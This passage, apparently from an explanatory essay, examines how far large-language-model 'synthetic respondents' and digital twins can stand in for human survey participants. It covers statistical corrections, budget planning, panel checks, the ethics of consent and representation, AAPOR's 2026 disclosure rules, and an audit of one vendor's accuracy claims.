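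The correlations found in practice are mostly near the top of the table. The twins that Peng and colleagues tested averaged about 0.2, so 500 people would be worth about 520. But results differ by task. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026), which used data from the Twin-2K-500 project, found a correlation of 0.86 for decisions to buy groceries at a given price, but only about 0.39 for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed description more likely than a general one that includes it. A correlation of 0.86 across people on a single question would make 500 people worth about 1,900, and one of 0.39 about 590.

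Hullman and colleagues describe a large application in which researchers added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35 between the predictions and the human answers. Better models would help only up to a point, because people often answer the same question differently on different days. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to measure the model's error would be just as satisfied using those answers alone.

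The number of distinct profiles matters too. In an example from Hou and Wang, the correlation between synthetic and human answers is 0.6. Combining answers from 100 people with synthetic answers for 900 further profiles is then as informative as surveying 148 people. Unlimited profiles would raise that to 156. Asking the model again about the same 900 would not add profiles.

### Dividing a budget between people and predictions

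*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) describes how to plan studies that combine people's answers with a model's predictions. People's answers are the standard, and the predictions count as extra observations that may or may not be informative. Before the study, researchers calculate the cheapest mix of the two for a given precision.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, give an example for an experiment that compares a persuasive message with no message. The budget is $5,000, a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. The best plan uses 970 people and 7,500 further profiles, with two predictions for each profile. It is about as precise as an experiment with 1,900 people, whereas the whole budget would have bought only 1,000.

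That example uses invented data in which the correlations between predictions and answers are about 0.64 and 0.77. With a correlation of 0.2, spending $150 on predictions for an ordinary survey average would give the researcher the equivalent of about 1,008 people, a gain of eight. Even in the favourable example, 97% of the money is spent on answers from people.

Researchers can also use human answers to fine-tune the model. Krsteski and colleagues compared this with using them for correction, and Hou and Wang read the results as a reason to save human answers for correction, at least with the budgets tested. If a survey has many questions, researchers can also give some of them more respondents. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) proposes choosing how many respondents each question gets before fieldwork, by predicting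 how hard the model's error on that question will be to correct.

### How many people a model is worth

PPI can't be used when nobody has yet answered a question, but researchers can use people's answers to similar questions to judge how far to trust the model. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) uses them to decide how many synthetic answers a researcher may count. For each question with a known human result, the method calculates a confidence interval from the first k synthetic answers. As k grows, the intervals narrow and begin to miss the human results. For 95% intervals, the method picks the largest k before the intervals miss on more than 2.5% of questions. The limit is 2.5% rather than 5% because the human results also have sampling error.

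After an adjustment for how much the researchers widen the intervals, k indicates how many real people the model is worth, as if each of its answers came from one of that many people, picked at random. The guarantee holds only on average across questions. Hou and Wang note that intervals could contain the truth 99% of the time for nine tenths of questions and 59% of the time for the rest, and still average 95%.

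Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, use a simpler definition. A model is worth r people if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. They asked 16 models to estimate the percentage of people who chose each answer. The models were worth 6 to 23 people on 961 questions from older surveys, and 7 to 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained. All 16 combined were worth only 25 people on the older surveys, because the models share most of their errors.

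A researcher can pool such a model with n real respondents by counting its estimate as r extra people:

estimate = (n × human average + r × synthetic estimate) / (n + r)

Averaged over many questions, the result is worth n + r people. This method adds a fixed number of people, whereas PPI increases the sample by a percentage. The comparison below assumes a model worth 23 people and twins whose answers correlate at 0.2 with people's.

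| Real respondents | Pooled with the model | Corrected with PPI |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 73 | 52 |
| 500 | 523 | 521 |
| 5,000 | 5,023 | 5,208 |

Pooling therefore looks attractive for very small samples, but it leaves part of the model's bias in every estimate. Half of the best model's squared error came from its worst tenth of questions, and a researcher can't tell in advance which questions those will be. Weighting the model by the size of the synthetic panel would be much worse. In an example from Hou and Wang, a researcher has about 100 human answers and a synthetic average with little sampling error but a bias of 10 points. The model should get 20% of the weight, but a calculation that ignores its bias would give it 96%.

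### Trust, correct or discard

PPI assumes a random sample of people, but many people invited to a company's survey never reply. Tigre and Souto offer a procedure for deciding what to do with a synthetic panel in this case. It distinguishes a panel with the wrong mix of people from one that gives the wrong answers for each kind of person. Reweighting can fix only the first problem. The procedure has three checks, ordered by cost.

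| Check | Continue | Caution | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles left after reweighting to match customers, as an effective share of the panel | Above 10% | 1–10% | Below 1% |
| Lowest correlation between different models' rankings of customer groups | Above 0.8 | 0.5–0.8 | Below 0.5 |
| Rise in people's answers for each one-point rise in synthetic answers, within each group | 0.5–1.5 | Outside that range | Opposite direction |

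The first check needs only customers' demographic details. A program learns to distinguish synthetic profiles from real customers and gives each profile a weight w, which is high if the profile is of a kind that the panel has too few of. The effective number of profiles is

(w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

If a few rare profiles receive most of the weight, a panel of 10,000 may have an effective size of 100. It may then contain too few older rural customers, for example, to support any conclusions about them.

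The second check can rule out a panel but can't show that it is right. When the best model in Bang and colleagues' tests was off by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Tigre and Souto therefore require human answers and the third check before anyone trusts a panel. Even then, the panel can be trusted only for the kind of question, population, model version and prompt tested.

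The third check does not detect a constant error. If a model puts every customer's interest 15 points too high, people's answers still rise by one point for each one-point rise in the synthetic answers. A tester should also compare the averages. Tigre and Souto call the thresholds defaults and apply them inconsistently. In their table, a value outside 0.5–1.5 is a reason for caution, but elsewhere they discard a group of customers for scoring 0.48.

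To correct a panel, they require a list of everyone invited, a record of who replied and a synthetic answer for each person on the list. A statistical model uses these, along with the replies, to predict every invited person's answer (μ) and chance of replying (π). The corrected result is the average over everyone invited of

μ + (Y − μ)/π for people who replied, and μ for people who did not

where Y is the person's actual answer. If people of a certain kind had a one-in-four chance of replying, the gap between actual and predicted answers counts four times for each of them, to cover the three who stayed silent.

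Combining synthetic answers with answers from people works only if those who didn't reply would have answered like those who did and have the same known characteristics. Tigre and Souto tested this assumption by hiding some answers in the American National Election Studies, where people rate the parties from 0 to 100. When the chance that an answer was hidden depended only on known characteristics, the average error was under 0.03 points. When it depended on the answer itself, the error was 5.3 to 5.7 points, and the 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. A customer survey that unhappy customers tend to ignore would have this problem, and no check on the synthetic panel would reveal it.

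Tigre and Souto also withdrew an earlier version of their correction after finding that its key term always cancelled out, so it could not correct the model's answers. It had seemed to work because its estimates came mostly from the human average. Anyone testing a correction should therefore compare it with the human sample alone as well as with the uncorrected panel.

### Small groups and new questions

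Correcting an overall result does not necessarily correct the results for each group within it. Tigre and Souto cite a case from Krsteski and colleagues in which this correction reduced bias by 45% for non-Hispanic White people but increased it by 59% for women.

The pharmacy could correct each group separately, but then it needs enough people in each. With 30 respondents from a group, the margin of error is about 18 points. A twin correlation of 0.2 would make the estimate only as precise as one from 31 people, and even a correlation of 0.6 would only reduce the margin to about 14 points.

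Bang and colleagues found a method that needs less human data. It starts with the real overall result and adds the model's estimate of how far a group differs from everyone. If the model predicts that 60% of all patients and 70% of younger ones will say yes, and the true overall figure is 51%, the estimate for younger patients is 51 + 10 = 61%. With their best model, Claude Fable 5.2, this made an estimate for a group as useful as asking 116 of its members, up from 27. Putting the overall result in the prompt raised that number to 163.

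The method relies on the model making similar errors for the group and for everyone. A model that caricatures the group would get the difference between the two wrong, and only answers from the group's members would reveal the error. The main results come from 20 broad groups in one American poll. For older surveys covering Africa and Latin America, the best model's national estimates were no more accurate than a survey of 17 people. Bang and colleagues advise keeping full human samples for populations that are underrepresented online and for any single question with high stakes.

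A correction may not carry over to another question either. The pharmacy can't subtract the same 9 points from the model's answer about home delivery, because PPI corrects one estimate and doesn't change the synthetic respondents. Human answers to related questions help somewhat. Bang and colleagues put real results from the same survey in the prompt. When those results included a closely matched question, such as a rating of another politician, the strongest models' estimates were worth more than five times as many people as before. Without a closely matched question, that number rose by 28% to 41% for four strong models.

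Asking fewer people every question works better than asking more people half of the questions. With an average of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people everything and pooling their answers with the best model's was equivalent to interviewing 81 people. Asking 100 people half the questions, and having the model use their answers to estimate the rest, was equivalent to interviewing 72.

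## When a model may be presented as speaking for people

With enough answers from people, a researcher can correct a model's estimate until it is right on average. That doesn't settle whether anyone may present the estimate as what people say. If a forecaster could predict an election perfectly, the country would still hold the election, because voting gives people the power to decide. Most surveys don't give people that power, so it is less obvious what they lose when a model answers in their place.

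### What a substitute leaves out

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with AI, including three commercial products. Ten were in favour with few or no reservations, and only one was mainly critical. Speed or scale was a reason in 14 of the 16, lower cost in eight, more diverse data in eight and protecting participants from harm in six.

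Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may fix practical faults such as invented facts and outdated attitudes, but argue that better performance alone cannot resolve the conflict between replacing participants with models and three purposes of participation. Representation means someone attends to participants' interests and responds when those interests change. Inclusion means participants have some power over the project, since they can refuse, withdraw, complain or report an unethical study to the authorities. Understanding depends on researchers being able to imagine themselves in a participant's place.

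To explain this last purpose, they describe an alien that wanders into a laboratory and nudges the mouse, entering a 2 on a seven-point scale that compares two websites. The researcher can't count this as a preference, because nothing shows that the alien has preferences or that the click expressed one. The argument works well for interviews, where the researcher has to interpret what someone means, but it is weaker for percentages. A pharmacy that has compared simulated and real answers to many similar questions can use simulated answers to predict real ones without assuming that the model has preferences.

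### Whether perfect accuracy would be enough

Suppose the pharmacy had a digital twin of every patient, and each twin always gave the answer the patient would have given. Patients would still not know that the pharmacy was thinking of closing its telephone line, so they could not ask why or organise against it. A twin might make the same complaint as the patient, but the pharmacy could delete the complaint without any patient finding out.

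Perfect accuracy would also make the problem of consent worse. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, states in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) that people may decide whether to take part and which questions to answer. If a patient won't tell the pharmacy how much she drinks, her digital twin could still be used to get an answer, and the more accurate the twin is, the more it reveals of what she chose to keep private.

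How much people lose when a model replaces them depends on what taking part would have given them. Ordinary surveys give them little power, because researchers choose the questions and clients may ignore the results. People replaced in a survey about toothpaste flavours lose little beyond a small payment, but residents replaced at a hearing on whether to close a clinic lose their chance to influence the decision. Coyne's distinction between raters who provide evidence and raters who hold authority applies here too, since accuracy can make a model good evidence without giving it the authority to decide on people's behalf. Agnew and colleagues accept that people may want to give up their role, but think they should be asked first and allowed to supervise the substitute.

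The pharmacy would also have to keep asking patients, because otherwise it would lose its evidence that the twins were still accurate. Agnew and colleagues point out that a model trained before 2018 would have missed the change in social media users' privacy concerns that began in March of that year.

### Whether simulation widens or narrows research

Supporters hope that simulated participants will let scientists study more kinds of people. In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, M. J. Crockett and Lisa Messeri warn that simulated participants could instead entrench practices that narrow the field and lead researchers to believe their findings apply more widely than they do. For example, a psychologist might test a theory on simulated people from 50 countries. If the model makes those societies look too similar, as the models tested by Eriksson and colleagues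 did, the theory could wrongly seem to hold in all of them.

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Jacy Anthis and colleagues treat such faults as problems researchers can work on. They name five: too little diversity, bias, a tendency to please the user, human-looking answers that come from processes unlike human ones, and failure in unfamiliar situations. They also note that making a model fairer can make it a worse simulator. Men made up about 90% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2024, so a simulation of them with equal numbers of men and women would be inaccurate. For now, they recommend simulation mainly for pilot and exploratory studies, where mistakes usually do less harm.

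Anthis and colleagues reply to critics, including Agnew and colleagues, that only empirical testing can show how good simulations will become. That is a fair answer to the practical objections, but no accuracy test can show whether people should have had a say. Anthis and colleagues only briefly discuss whether anyone should build such simulations.

The limits of human research are a stronger argument for using models. People who decline to take part differ from those who agree, and researchers can't realistically afford to test a large-scale policy change on a whole country. *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to Crockett and Messeri, adds that studies across cultures are expensive, that some marginalised communities resist conventional recruitment and that nobody can recruit people from the past. It recommends using models as tools alongside human validation,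 not as replacements for participants.

A skewed human sample is a good reason to look for a better method, but it doesn't show that a model is better. It is also hardest to check a model's accuracy for the people surveys miss. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for AAPOR, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) expect synthetic responses to be less accurate for populations that are more expensive to reach. If nobody has ever surveyed a group, a seller has no human results to show that its model represents that group.

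Simulation can still help such a group if it leads someone to ask its members. For instance, a simulated test might suggest that migrant farm workers will misread a form, which gives the designer a reason to recruit some of them. Using the simulation to replace them in the dataset would leave them as excluded as before, and Agnew and colleagues object to that use in particular.

### Simulated voters

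Political parties have long used focus groups to learn how voters think, and some people now propose simulating these groups. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab about "Fake Plastic Voters", a paper in which Novelli and colleagues set out when a party may do this.

Under their rules, a party should not use a simulated group to find out how voters feel or make sense of politics, because silences, embarrassment and body language are part of the evidence. A party may use one to help choose between options, such as two messages, depending on how risky the decision is and how closely the simulation resembles voters. Novelli accepts simulation for internal brainstorming but not for deciding whether to join an alliance.

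A persona that a chatbot invents is the least faithful simulation, and it tends to behave like an average voter. Novelli worries that it will miss the outliers who change other people's minds. A digital twin of a real voter may be the most faithful, but it raises the most legal difficulties. Novelli therefore favours a synthetic population that reproduces the distribution of voters' traits without copying any individual.

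Speed makes simulation tempting even when the rules advise against it. In *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (Campaigns & Elections, 2026), Allen Porter imagines a campaign manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. The model may give a convincing answer within minutes, but that answer doesn't come from any voter. Porter considers politics harder to simulate than stable consumer markets because political opinion can change quickly.

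Novelli's rules mainly protect a party from making a bad decision. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a Syracuse University professor whom Karpas also interviewed, worries about the effect on voters. Political leaders influence what the public thinks about, so if they get their picture of public opinion from AI and repeat it to voters, that artificial picture could start to shape real opinion. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* describes a similar risk, that AI will make it harder to distinguish measuring opinion from manufacturing it.

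That is still a prediction, but simulated results have already reached the public as polls. In March 2026, the news site Axios reported on a maternal health survey commissioned by the organisation Heartland Forward. According to the results, 88% of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem, but only 43.6% understood that the American rate is higher than in peer nations. A note at the bottom explained that Aaru had produced the answers with AI agents. 50+1 (2026), a site that averages polls, documented this case and another AI-generated "poll" from the same month by the Public Sentiment Institute.

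The note disclosed the method, but readers were more likely to remember and repeat the claim that nearly nine in ten Americans held a view. The figure for what Americans understand needs particular caution, because synthetic responses have been badly wrong about people's knowledge in other tests, including the Baltimore study.

50+1 excludes any poll with AI-generated respondents from its averages, even if the pollster also interviewed people. It reasons that a poll has to ask people what they think, and that averaging works because different pollsters make partly different mistakes. Synthetic results often rely on similar data, including earlier polls, so they are likely to share errors. If pollsters use synthetic answers and models are trained on those polls, each could repeat the other's mistakes.

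Accuracy doesn't require excluding all results that mix human and synthetic answers, since a researcher can use a random human sample to remove a model's bias. But a site that collects hundreds of polls may struggle to tell a carefully corrected poll from a small survey padded with synthetic answers.

### What professional bodies require

AAPOR's members amended their code in June 2026 to deal with such cases. The code now defines respondents as human beings and states that nobody should use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. Researchers who include AI-generated responses in a study of public opinion must identify them, explain how they produced them, and report the number of human responses. If a pharmacy combined answers from 500 patients with simulated answers for 20,000 others, it would have to report 500 human responses and make clear that not all the participants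 were human.

AAPOR's March draft of the revised code referred to "silicon samples" and "synthetic samples", but the final version refers to "responses". Rothschild and colleagues had recommended that term in May, because generating answers with a model is not a way of sampling people.

AAPOR's members pledge to follow the code. The association expects other survey researchers to follow it too, but it does not certify anyone's competence. Under the June wording, nobody should have called the Heartland Forward study a survey, even with the note at the bottom.

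Rothschild and colleagues rate synthetic responses as the riskiest of the main AI uses they examined, especially when synthetic responses replace people entirely. They see less risk in using them to test a questionnaire before fieldwork. They recommend that every study disclose what the AI did, how many people responded, and how humans checked the results. They report that researchers have not agreed on whether or when AI-generated responses can stand in for human ones.

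*How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) states that real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Its researchers do use AI to write code and sort people's written answers into categories, and they disclose any meaningful use. AI can also ask the questions, as "Charlotte" does in phone interviews for the British firm Prime Radiant (Key, 2026, *It's kind of like magic*). Under AAPOR's definitions, such a study could still be a poll, because people give the answers.

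The International Chamber of Commerce and the industry association ESOMAR publish an international code for market researchers. Its 2025 revision explicitly covers AI, synthetic data and synthetic personas, according to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*. Journal of Cyber Policy's *ESOMAR announces major update to the ICC/ESOMAR International Code* calls the revision the most substantial in nearly a decade.

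In their Nature essay *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*, Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) treat the replacement of respondents as a real risk but point out that survey research has adapted to new technology before. Five of the nine authors also worked on the AAPOR task force report, so the two publications are not independent.

The disclosure rules are reasonable, even though many of the people behind them earn their living by interviewing people and so have reason to be wary of a cheaper competitor. Honest sellers can easily comply, and readers can't judge the result without the information the rules require.

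### Six questions to ask about a claim

Anyone who reads that a model represents customers, voters or the public can ask six questions.

1. **Which people is the claim about?** The seller should name the target population and say who is missing from the data.
2. **What will the result be used for?** D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, argue that the test has to match the use. In their European test, the model with the smallest errors for individuals did not always reproduce the spread of answers best. If people have a right to influence the decision, no level of accuracy is enough.
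3. **What human data is behind it?** This includes how many people supplied data, what they answered or did, when they did so and what they agreed to.
4. **Which questions did the testers use?** A buyer needs the full list, the date of each test and the score of a simple guess. The best questions are ones whose answers the model could not have seen.
5. **How large are the errors for subgroups?** An accurate overall result can hide large errors that cancel out.
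6. **Who ran the test?** An outside tester who published the predictions before collecting human answers would be the most convincing.

### One vendor's figure

StatSocial reports an average error of 3.3 points for its digital twins, much lower than the error in Pew's test, so a buyer has good reason to ask how the company arrived at that figure. The table applies the six questions to StatSocial's *The proof behind the panel* (2026), a one-page marketing document.

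| Question | What StatSocial states | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Population | More than 100 million American adults, including audiences that traditional research can't reach | Who has no twin, and how the panel for a study is chosen |
| Use | Testing advertisements, setting prices, forecasting the effect of campaigns | Any test of these uses |
| Human data | Individuals' observed behaviour, interests and demographics | How old the data is, and whether people agreed to have a twin |
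| Test questions | 30 studies on 19 topics, compared with sources such as Pew, Gallup and the Census | The questions, the dates, the error in each study and a simple guess for comparison |
| Subgroup error | Nothing | Errors by age, race, party or any other group |
| Tester | No outside tester | Who ran the studies and chose the benchmarks |

The average could hide serious failures. If 27 of the studies were off by 2 points and the other three by 15, the average would still be 3.3. The average also depends on how many answer options the questions had. If a model wrongly moves 10 points of support from one option to another, the mean absolute error is 10 points on a yes/no question but only 2 on a question with ten options, because eight of the options have no error.

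The only individual result in the document is the 2024 presidential vote. The twins' votes were 49.2% for Donald Trump and 49.1% for Kamala Harris. The actual figures were 49.9% and 48.4%, so both estimates were off by 0.7 points. But splitting the same total evenly between the candidates would have put both estimates off by only 0.75 points. StatSocial also doesn't say whether the twins "voted" before the election or after it, when the model could have learned the result.

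This evidence gives the least support to StatSocial's claim that it covers people whom traditional research can't reach. Most of its benchmarks come from surveys, and a survey that didn't reach these people can't show whether their twins are accurate. The company also advertises "probability-panel accuracy", although such panels had a smaller error than its twins in its own comparison.

The tests also don't match what the company sells. Comparing the twins with published survey percentages can show whether they reproduce known opinions, but not whether they can pick the more effective of two advertisements. StatSocial builds each twin from one person's behaviour, but it reports no comparison between a twin and that person.

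On this evidence, StatSocial can say that its simulated percentages differed from published ones by an average of 3.3 points across 30 studies. A client who tests an advertisement on the twins can say that the model predicts a favourable response, but neither the client nor StatSocial can say that American consumers like the advertisement until someone has asked them.
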